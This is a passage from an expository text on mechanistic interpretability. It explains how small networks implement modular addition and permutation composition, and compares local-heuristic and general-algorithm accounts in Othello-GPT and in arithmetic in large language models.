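Li, Guo and Andreas describe their patterns as necessary but not sufficient evidence for the procedures. Prefix patching tracks when information about the first permutation moves towards the end of the sequence, so a different computation that moved it at the same rate would produce the same map. The attention patterns in the associative models were less tidy than a single tree of pairs and fours. The parity-associative models combined the non-parity part of the state differently from run to run, and may rely partly on memorised cases. A more direct test would take the activation that supposedly holds the product of four permutations,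 swap it between two unrelated sequences, and compare the output with the state that the new product implies.

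## Modular arithmetic: testing a claim about the whole algorithm

The patching results for permutations were consistent with an associative procedure, but other computations could have produced the same pattern. Researchers can test a proposed algorithm more fully with addition modulo a prime. The task is small enough to run a network on every possible input, and a single formula can describe the algorithm from the input to the logits. Researchers can then replace parts of the network with the formula and see whether the network's predictions change.

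### Adding numbers by adding angles

The best-known algorithm places the numbers 0 to p − 1 evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. It adds two numbers by adding their angles, and passing a full turn has the same effect as taking the remainder on division by p. With p = 7, each step is about 51.4°, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. Their angles add up to 411.4°, or one full turn plus 51.4°. That is the angle of 1, the remainder when 3 + 5 = 8 is divided by 7.

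A network can store a position on the circle as a cosine and a sine. It can also use circles with different *frequencies*. On the circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle θₐ = 2πka/p, so each increase of 1 moves k steps around instead of one. Two trigonometric identities then add the angles:

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

sin(θₐ + θ_b) = sin θₐ cos θ_b + cos θₐ sin θ_b

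Multiplying values from the two inputs is the hard part, because a weighted sum cannot do it. Scoring a possible answer c is easier:

cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c) = cos(θₐ + θ_b) cos θ_c + sin(θₐ + θ_b) sin θ_c

For a given c, cos θ_c and sin θ_c are fixed numbers, so the network's final matrix can use them as weights. Adding up the scores from all the frequencies in use gives the logit:

logit(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

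A trained network may also give each frequency its own weight. The table shows the unweighted logits for p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5.

| Frequency | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
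| Sum | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With a single frequency, the right answer already ranks first with a score of 1, but its neighbours on the circle score 0.62. With three frequencies, the waves all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere, so the right answer scores 3 and the others score −0.5. Extra frequencies matter more when p is large. With p = 113, the runner-up scores 0.998 on any single frequency.

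### Checking the formula against a trained transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The network has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and learned to answer the rest almost perfectly.

The analysis began with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a pattern as a sum of waves. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were strong in the network's vectors for the input numbers, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nothing about the task makes these five more suitable than the others.

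They next examined the combined matrix that turns the 512 neuron activations into 113 logits. Its rank was about 10, so the logits depended almost entirely on ten weighted sums of the activations. The formula predicts exactly ten, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. The sums also had roughly the predicted values, with a multiple of cos(θₐ + θ_b) or sin(θₐ + θ_b) explaining 93% to 98% of the variance in each.

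The whole formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits. There are about 1.4 million logits, one for every combination of a, b and c, and the fit had only five adjustable numbers, one weight per frequency.

Finally, they replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the cross-entropy loss.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with fitted formulas, each using one frequency | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
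| Keep only the cosine and sine of θₐ + θ_b in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten predicted directions in the MLP's activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with the five-frequency formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten predicted directions | 5.27 |

Guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so removing the ten directions destroys the network's ability to add. Ablating any one of the five key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while ablating any other frequency did not raise it. These ablations remove waves spread over many neurons, so ablating neurons one at a time could easily have missed them.

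Several replacements improved the loss, which suggests that the network's deviations from the formula are mostly noise. But the improvements are tiny in absolute terms because the network was already almost certain of every answer. The more important result is that such a simple formula can replace the network without increasing the loss. A successful edit to an Othello board shows that one variable affects the output, whereas this formula accounts for nearly all of the output.

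The evidence is weaker for the middle step. Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP's activations contain the cosine and sine of the summed angles, but they didn't show how its ReLU neurons produce them.

### Following the algorithm through training

The network took time to learn this algorithm. It soon got every training pair right while still failing on new ones, and its test accuracy jumped only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. To find out what happened before the jump, Nanda and colleagues turned two of their ablations into measures they could apply throughout training.

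*Restricted loss* is the loss after keeping only a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies in the logits. It measures how well the network would do with the clock algorithm alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so a network that has memorised the training pairs should still do well on them without these five.

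| Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

In the first phase, the network memorises the training pairs. In the second, it increasingly relies on the clock algorithm, even for pairs it has memorised, so removing the key frequencies does more and more damage. In the third, *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters, removes the memorised answers that were spoiling its predictions on new pairs.

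At epoch 9,000, someone looking only at test results would have concluded that the network had only memorised its training data, although the general algorithm was largely in place. But these two measures can't predict the jump in a new network, because calculating them requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use.

### Clocks and pizzas

A network can arrange its number vectors in circles without using the clock algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and found a second algorithm that starts from the same circles. One of their networks had ordinary attention, while the other had constant attention, which just added up information from the two inputs before passing it to the MLP.

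Their "pizza" algorithm averages the two positions instead of adding the angles. The average is the midpoint between them, which generally lies inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(πk(a − b)/p) × (cos(πk(a + b)/p), sin(πk(a + b)/p))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. These are the four pairs that add up to 1 modulo 7, with k = 1:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Direction doubled | Distance from the centre |
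|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 205.7° | 51.4° | 1.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 25.7° | 51.4° | 0.90 |
| 3 and 5 | 205.7° | 51.4° | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | 25.7° | 51.4° | 0.22 |

The midpoints lie on both sides of the centre, but doubling the direction always gives 51.4°, the angle of 1. A network can do this approximately without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. The distance from the centre remains as a factor in the logit:

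logit(c) = Σₖ |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For 3 and 5, the right answer now gets 0.62 at k = 1, and its neighbours get 0.39. For 2 and 6, the scores are 0.22 and 0.14. The pizza algorithm therefore separates the right answer from its neighbours least when the two inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, while the clock formula gives the right answer the same logit for every pair.

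A probe for the cosine and sine of each input would succeed in both networks. Even a probe for the angle of a + b could, because the pizza algorithm also computes that angle. Zhong and colleagues therefore used two tests that depend on how the network combines its inputs.

The first compares gradients, which measure how a small change to each input's vector would affect a logit. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two vectors, so a small change has the same effect whichever vector it alters. The clock algorithm multiplies values from one vector by values from the other, so the effects generally differ. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 99.4% in the constant-attention network and 33.4% in the ordinary one. The 99.4% is unsurprising, because constant attention makes the network add its inputs whatever it does afterwards.

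The second test measures how much the logit of the right answer depends on a − b:

distance irrelevance = (average spread among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread among all pairs)

Spread here means standard deviation. The ratio is 0 if a − b completely determines the logit. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one, as expected if the first uses the pizza algorithm and the second uses the clock. Zhong and colleagues treat this test as the decisive evidence for the pizza algorithm, and use symmetric gradients mainly to rule out the clock.

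They also reduced the constant-attention network's number vectors to one circle at a time and compared its logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, but the clock formula still explained about 75%. A formula can fit most of the output and still describe the wrong algorithm, so it is important to test a pattern that the candidate algorithms predict differently.

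The pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three. Circles with different frequencies place different pairs of inputs on opposite sides, so each circle can handle pairs that the others handle poorly. The clock network reached 100% accuracy with three circles.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many one-layer networks, varying the attention from constant to ordinary. Networks closer to ordinary attention tended to learn clocks and those closer to constant attention tended to learn pizzas, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks had to be closer to ordinary attention before they switched to clocks, and some networks may combine the two algorithms. Only about a third of the successful one-layer networks had number vectors arranged in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Finding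 a clock in one network is therefore weak evidence that another network has one.

### How the MLP doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input to check that it doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the MLP's neurons do this. It studied transformers with constant attention, again on addition modulo 59.

Almost every neuron in their main network responds mostly to a single frequency. Its input is a wave shifted by some angle φ, and its output weights form a wave shifted by almost exactly 2φ. The shifts of the different neurons are spread fairly evenly around the circle. If s = 2πk(a + b)/p is the angle of the sum and t = 2πkc/p is the angle of a possible answer, adding up infinitely many such neurons would give an integral over a full turn:

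∫ ReLU(cos(s/2 + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(s − t)

The left side contains half the angle of the sum, which the midpoint provides, and the right side contains the whole angle. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral much as one estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, with each neuron supplying one rectangle.

Yip and colleagues checked every input and found that the error of this approximation was 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also derived a guaranteed upper limit on the error from the network's weights alone. This limit was much looser, at 48% to 70%, partly because they could not efficiently calculate how errors from neighbouring rectangles cancel. The explanation also did not fit every network. Of 151 networks trained from different random seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all their neurons,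 and 54 of those had roughly evenly spread shifts.

They also found that the logits of their main "pizza" network fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. This happens because most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one. The weak response adds a term proportional to −cos(2πk(a − b)/p) to the right answer's logit, raising it where the pizza algorithm is weakest and lowering it where the algorithm is strongest. The logit then depends less on a − b, which makes it more like the clock algorithm's. When they counted only the absolute-value part of each ReLU, the pizza formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85. Identifying the algorithm from the logits alone is therefore risky, even with a test designed to tell the two apart.

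### Matrices or cosets

Researchers have disagreed more sharply about permutations. The networks they disagree about receive two permutations, a and b, and must output the single permutation ab that has the same effect as applying b and then a. Researchers still use this task, which is much smaller than tracking a sequence of 100 permutations. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains networks on 40% of the 14,400 pairs of permutations of five objects and tests them on the other 8,640.

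Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that includes the clock as a special case. One can write a permutation as a five-by-five matrix, with a 1 in row j and column i if it moves object i to place j, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab. To score a possible answer c, one multiplies by the matrix for the inverse of c and adds up the diagonal, a sum called the *trace*:

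logit(c) = trace(matrix of a × matrix of b × matrix of c⁻¹)

For these matrices, the trace equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, which is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other. Smaller matrices can follow the same multiplication rule. The standard representation uses a four-by-four version of the matrices above, and the sign representation uses a one-by-one matrix, which is +1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. For addition modulo p, the matrices are two-by-two rotations, and the trace is 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is the clock formula.

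Chughtai and colleagues' evidence resembled that for the clock. In a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, the traces for the standard and sign matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and the matrices' entries explained almost all of the variance in the input vectors. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard matrix of ab raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, while removing the parts that matched a or b alone made no difference. They concluded that the network stores the matrices and multiplies them.

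Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks with the same design and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons receive only a few distinct values from each input. For example, one neuron might detect whether ab moves object 1 to place 5, which happens when b moves object 1 to some place and a moves whatever is there to place 5. The neuron assigns the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the value of the place where b puts object 1 and subtracts the value of the place whose object a moves to place 5. The result is zero exactly when the two places are the same.

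Such a neuron sorts permutations into *cosets*, here sets of 24 permutations that all send the same object to the same place. If the neuron for object 1 and place 5 fires, ab does not send object 1 to place 5, and the network favours answers that don't either. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so one neuron misses some mismatches and other neurons have to detect them. Neurons for all 25 combinations of object and place are enough to identify ab.

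Stander and colleagues found at least some concentration on cosets in over 99.2% of the neurons in 228 networks. They also tested their account with interventions on 128 of these networks.

| Intervention | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the vectors for the two inputs | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs to the neurons | 100% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% |

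The last intervention also reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account explains why, since taking the absolute value lets each neuron detect all the mismatches on its own. Stander and colleagues say the matrix account does not predict this, and they found no evidence of matrix multiplication apart from the one-by-one sign matrix.

The two teams could interpret similar evidence differently because their accounts predict much the same logits. For each object that ab and c send to the same place, there is one coset that contains both permutations, so the number of these shared cosets equals the trace of the five-by-five matrix. We therefore can't tell from the logits, or from an ablation that removes the whole pattern, whether the network counts cosets or computes the trace.

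### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used a stricter test. They argue that anyone who understands how a network works should need less work to prove that it is accurate than it would take to try every input. Their programs take a network's weights and an explanation of how it works, and calculate an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. If the explanation is wrong, the guaranteed accuracy may be too low to be useful, but it will never be higher than the network's actual accuracy.

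The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of inputs, it calculates how far the correct answer's logit exceeds every other logit in this network, and an upper bound on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must answer that pair correctly. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs that pass this test.

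For the coset account, the guarantee was 0% on all 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained. The account specifies when a neuron's total should be zero, but not how large it should be otherwise or the exact output weights, so the program had to use the worst case for everything unspecified. Wu and colleagues report no separate program for the matrix account, which does not explain how ReLU neurons would multiply matrices.

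Their own account combines the two. In the standard representation, every permutation's matrix rearranges the same five evenly spaced vectors. Each neuron uses a pair of these vectors, one for each input, which explains why its values both match entries of the matrices and are constant on cosets. They prove that weights with both of these properties must have this form.

The new account also requires that all 25 pairs of vectors appear among the neurons, with equal total weight, and that every neuron use the same five values for the middle places. The logit for c then depends only on how c differs from ab, so checking the idealised network on one pair of inputs is enough to verify it on all 14,400.

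This account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, and computing the guarantee took about a third as long as checking every pair. For roughly half the networks, the guarantee was 0%. Many of those did not fit the account, because some used different values in different neurons and others lacked some of the pairs. Yet all the networks had both properties that the earlier teams had found, so finding those properties is not enough to explain the whole computation.

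Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and got results in the same direction. Passing those tests was therefore only weak evidence for the account, although failing them could have been strong evidence against it. With proofs, a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% is weaker evidence against one, because the explanation may be partly correct and the program's assumptions about it too cautious.

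### A common template for clocks and pizzas

By 2024, researchers had described several algorithms for closely related tasks. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the ones for modular addition are versions of a single strategy. This strategy is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only 10 is in both cosets.

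A prime modulus has no such factors, so they define *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that are close together on the circle for a given frequency. With p = 7 and frequency 1, the order around the circle is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and a wave that peaks at 0 is positive at 6, 0 and 1. With frequency 2, the order is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, and the wave that peaks at 0 is positive at 3, 0 and 4. Only 0 is in both sets. A network can find the answer by combining several such sets, whether it computes them with the clock or the pizza algorithm.

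They also calculated how many frequencies this takes. For frequencies chosen at random, the following number is enough to put the right answer's logit ahead of all the others by more than δm, with probability at least ρ:

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here m is the number of frequencies and n is the modulus. With n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough, and a modulus ten times larger needs only six. The number of frequencies in McCracken and colleagues' trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. However, the simplest kind of MLP, with one hidden layer and no learned number vectors, used nearly every available frequency, and they do not know why.

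The experiments covered clock networks, pizza networks and MLPs with up to four layers. In all of these, the input to each first-layer neuron was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, and replacing neurons with fitted waves usually did not reduce accuracy. With a composite modulus, 66, the networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets, which is what we would expect if they used something like the theorem.

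The common template explains why these networks need only a few frequencies, but it cannot replace the earlier accounts because it does not specify whether a logit should depend on a − b. Predicting which pairs are difficult for a network still requires the tests for clocks and pizzas. McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for every group, which would cover both modular addition and permutations. For permutations, they rely on Stander and colleagues' account and do not discuss the gaps that Wu and colleagues found in it.

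### Multiplication in a different order

The choice of variable can also make a simple algorithm look complicated, as black and white labels did for Othello. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, unlike networks trained on addition. Nguyen's *The Discrete-Log Clock* (June 2026) showed that this pattern came from listing the numbers in their usual order.

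Multiplication becomes addition if one replaces each number with its logarithm. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3:

| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The power is the number's *discrete logarithm*. Multiplying 3 by 5 means adding their logarithms, 1 and 5, to get 6. Powers of 3 repeat after six steps, so 6 counts as 0, which is the logarithm of 1. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 15 leaves a remainder of 1. A network that places numbers around a circle in this order can multiply them by adding angles.

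Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 113, with the same settings Nanda and colleagues used for addition. The table compares its Fourier transform in the two orders. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when a few dominate.

| Measure | Usual order | Order of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the number vectors | 0.07 | 0.58 |
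| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The same pattern appeared for ten primes between 59 and 113, and for about 80% of random seeds with the prime 113. It is unlikely to be an artifact of reordering, because an arbitrary order would not concentrate almost every neuron on a single frequency.

Nguyen reports no ablations or replacements, however, so the evidence for the algorithm is weaker than it is for addition. Sparse frequencies are also consistent with either the pizza or the clock algorithm. The four key frequencies, 2, 8, 47 and 56, make a sharp test possible. Two numbers whose logarithms differ by 56 are always negatives of each other, such as 5 and 108. The waves at frequencies 2, 8 and 56 have the same value for both numbers, and only the wave at 47 differs. If the network works as Nguyen describes, ablating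 frequency 47 should make it confuse each answer with its negative but still mostly distinguish between other answers.

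## One general algorithm or many local rules

The Othello edits showed that Othello-GPT's later layers use its internal board, but they would have worked equally well whether the network computes that board by one general procedure or by thousands of local rules. To find out which, researchers have to examine the parts that compute the board, mostly individual neurons. Researchers have asked the same question about addition in large language models, and their answers appear to contradict each other.

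### A rule for one line of the board

In 2024, Jennifer Lin and three colleagues tried to work out how Othello-GPT computes the state of the board from a list of moves, and the legal moves from the state of the board. One neuron they traced, in the network's second layer, marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied.

The neuron needs only information available early in the network. At the position of the latest move, the residual stream already contains that move, and the first layer's attention heads have added a list of the squares played so far. When the neuron's conditions hold, it activates and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. This shifts the internal board towards "yours" on all three squares, meaning their discs belong to whoever just played A4.

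This is a sensible guess. D4 is one of the four squares filled at the start, so if B4 and C4 are occupied, there is an unbroken line of discs from A4 to D4. A legal move has to flip something, and this line is one of the places where it could do so. But the neuron checks only whether the squares are occupied, not who owns the discs on them. Suppose White has just played A4:

| B4, C4 and D4 before the move | Flipped in this line | B4, C4 and D4 after the move | The neuron's guess: all white |
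|---|---|---|---|
| Black, black, white | B4 and C4 | White, white, white | Right |
| Black, white, black | B4 | White, white, black | Wrong about D4 |
| Black, black, black, with no white disc closing the line | None | Black, black, black | Wrong about all three |

In the last case, A4 must have been legal because of another line. Lin's team found that when the neuron misfires on B4 or C4, the network takes more layers to reach the correct owner of the square. The decoded contents of a square also changed back and forth between layers in many other positions.

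Probe accuracy also rises with depth, as it would for almost any procedure spread over several layers. The mine/yours/empty probes that Nanda and colleagues trained were 90.9% accurate after the first layer, 97.2% after the third and 99.6% after the seventh. The misfiring neuron is better evidence for local rules than this rise, because it makes a specific mistake that follows from a condition it doesn't check.

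### Neurons that recognise legal moves

The second half of the task is finding the legal moves on a known board. Each legal move depends on a pattern along a line, such as an empty C4, a black disc on C5 and a white one on C6 on White's turn. Lin's team counted 1,036 such patterns and looked for neurons that detect them.

They counted a neuron as "on" when its activation exceeded a threshold, then compared when it was on with which patterns were present across 60,000 boards. In the second half of the network, 610 neurons each matched a set of patterns that make the same move legal, with an F1 score above 0.99. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 (the layers are numbered 0 to 7) covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% when the team counted all neurons with an F1 score above 0.9.

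The true coverage may be slightly higher. The total of 1,036 includes lines from all 64 squares, but nobody can play on the four centre squares. Leaving out the 76 lines that start there gives 960 patterns. If none of the matched patterns was among those 76, coverage of the remaining 960 would be about 81%.

To test whether these neurons affect the predictions, Lin's team ablated them on boards that contained their patterns.

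| Neurons ablated | Average change in the probability of the move they detect |
|---|---|
| Layers 3 to 6 | −1.5% |
| Layer 7, the last | +15% |

In layers 3 to 6, the probability of other squares changed by only 0.03% on average, so the effect was specific to the right move. It was also small, as one would expect if several neurons detect the same pattern or later layers compensate for the loss.

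Neurons in the last layer have the opposite effect, lowering the logit of the move whose patterns they detect. Lin's team suggests that this comes from training on random games, in which every legal move is equally likely. A move that is legal along three lines might receive three boosts from the middle layers, while a move that is legal along one line receives only one, so the network would need to even out the difference. If an experimenter ablated pattern neurons in every layer at once, the two effects could partly cancel.

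The team's best guess was that Othello-GPT is a collection of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

### Describing neurons with decision trees

Finding rules by hand is slow, and people notice the tidy examples first. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fitted a decision tree to every neuron. A decision tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is E2 yours?" The questions could be about the contents of any square, the latest move, or the discs that move flipped. Each tree was limited to four questions in a row and was trained on 6,000 games.

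In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation (R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The limit of four questions probably excluded some neurons that do follow rules, because a move that flips three discs in a line requires five conditions: an empty square, three of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own.

Singh and colleagues also replaced the well-described neurons with their trees across whole layers. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas deleting the same neurons or fixing them at their average values sharply reduced accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees had an advantage because they received the true board instead of the network's own version of it. The result therefore shows that the rules describe what these neurons output, but not how the network obtains the facts the rules depend on.

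A second experiment tested individual rules. For each square, Singh and colleagues chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They ablated the neurons whose trees respond to one pattern, then compared positions containing only that pattern with control positions containing only the other. The table gives results for the 48 squares outside the middle four-by-four block.

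| Probability of the legal move after ablation | Matching pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Below 1% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The neurons clearly matter more for the pattern their trees describe. The distinction was weaker near the centre, and over all 60 squares the last row became 5.8% against 1.5%. But even in the outer squares, a matching move kept at least a tenth of its probability about two-thirds of the time. Some of those moves may also have been legal along a third line. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network also predicts moves in ways the trees don't capture.

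In 2025, Jim Maar identified circuits in Othello-GPT that carry changes of disc ownership forward from one move to later positions in the sequence. These circuits apply across the whole board, whatever the arrangement of discs, so no set of local rules describes them. Singh and colleagues discuss this work as a limit on their own account. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, which is also a general operation. Othello-GPT therefore seems to combine local rules with broader mechanisms, but neither study measures how much of the board state each computes.

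The rules all seem to act on the same internal representation of the board. Singh and colleagues erased the directions their probe used for each square at the end of layer 5 and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three labels. They found no second linear copy of the board that some of the rules could be using.

### Legal moves before the full board

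If the network always computed the board before the legal moves, the correct moves should never appear at an earlier layer than the board. To test this, Nanda and colleagues found, for each position, the first layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right and the first layer at which the top-ranked moves were exactly the legal ones. They got moves from a middle layer by applying the network's final matrix to the activation there. From about move 30, the legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on.

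The comparison might seem unfair, since one wrong square in a far corner counts as a failure even if no legal move depends on it. But late in the game, moves still came before the board under two looser standards, one requiring only 90% of the squares to be correct and the other only the squares that make each legal move possible.

Late in an Othello game, few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move, so a network could often guess legal moves correctly from which squares are empty and a few facts about their surroundings. Nanda and colleagues propose that Othello-GPT has several circuits for predicting moves, or that it starts with simple guesses and refines them using its internal board representation. The second possibility fits their finding that editing this representation still changes the predictions late in the game.

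Performance also gets worse at this stage. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, November 2026) measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games. This is a stricter measure than whether the top-ranked move is legal. The total stayed low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58. The rise might come from rules that are only approximately right, but it could equally come from a general procedure that loses accuracy as the game gets longer.

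### What an exact algorithm would look like in parallel

Finding many small rules does not prove that a network lacks a general algorithm. A program that checks legal moves with a few nested loops also performs many local checks when it runs. A parallel machine would run those checks at the same time, and someone who saw them one by one might never guess that a short program had produced them.

Binary addition gives an exact example. People add column by column from the right and carry as they go, but a circuit can work out every carry at once. There is a carry into the fourth column if any of these conditions holds:

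- both digits in the third column are 1
- both digits in the second column are 1, and the third column contains at least one 1
- both digits in the first column are 1, and the second and third columns each contain at least one 1

For 3 + 5, or 011 + 101, the third condition holds, and the answer is 1000. Adding two eight-digit numbers takes 36 such checks. Each check is a local rule of the same form as those Singh and colleagues extracted, a set of alternatives that each require several facts to be true together. Yet the circuit is always correct, and one short template generates all its checks for numbers of any length. Circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that studies such circuits, has a similar criterion. A family of circuits is *uniform* if a single program can generate the circuit for every input size.

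By this standard, the two halves of Othello-GPT's task look different. A single template generates every pattern that makes a move legal. If the network had an accurate detector for each pattern, it would implement that part of Othello's rules exactly, written out square by square. The coverage of 75% to 91% suggests that it comes close.

The A4 neuron is harder to defend in this way, because its rule is sometimes false. But a network with too few layers to replay the game may be unable to do better. It finishes computing the boards at earlier positions only in its later layers, too late for the current position to use them. It therefore has to start from incomplete information, and one way to do that is to guess from the occupied squares and then correct the guess.

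The limit on depth explains why the network would use many small parallel steps, but it does not show that those steps amount to an exact algorithm. One test would be whether all the rules have counterparts on the equivalent lines of the board, as they would if a common template described them. Even if they all do, the template might exist only in the researchers' description. Nothing in the network forces what it learns about A4 to carry over to H4, so it may have to learn each case separately and could be worst at the rarest ones.

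### Bags of heuristics in language models

Large language models can answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any working. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J do this. The study covered all four basic operations and used only prompts that the models answered correctly.

Patching activations from prompts with other answers showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and later layers produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, these components preserved 96% of the correct answer's normalised logit when everything else was replaced with average values. Only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were necessary.

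Nikankin and colleagues then examined when each neuron is active. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number, to results with a certain remainder, or to two equal numbers. No single rule of this kind gives the answer to 226 − 68, but their effects add up. If one neuron raises the logits of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers below 165, then 158 gets three boosts while 168 and 178 get two.

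An automatic procedure classified 91% of the important neurons as implementing at least one such heuristic. The standard was fairly loose, since a neuron qualified if its overlap with the prompts that fit a heuristic exceeded 0.6. The ablations are stronger evidence. On prompts where a heuristic applied, removing all of its neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The drop was generally smaller on other prompts.

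The prompts that the model answered incorrectly matched more heuristics than those it answered correctly, but the neurons together gave slightly less support to the right answer. This suggests that the errors did not come from a lack of suitable rules for some sums. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorise every sum nor follow a robust algorithm. They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training and found that the heuristics developed gradually and already accounted for most of its accuracy at the earliest checkpoint they tested.

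### Adding numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied nearly the same set of models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

They proposed that the models represent a number a by its size and by its position on four circles, with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

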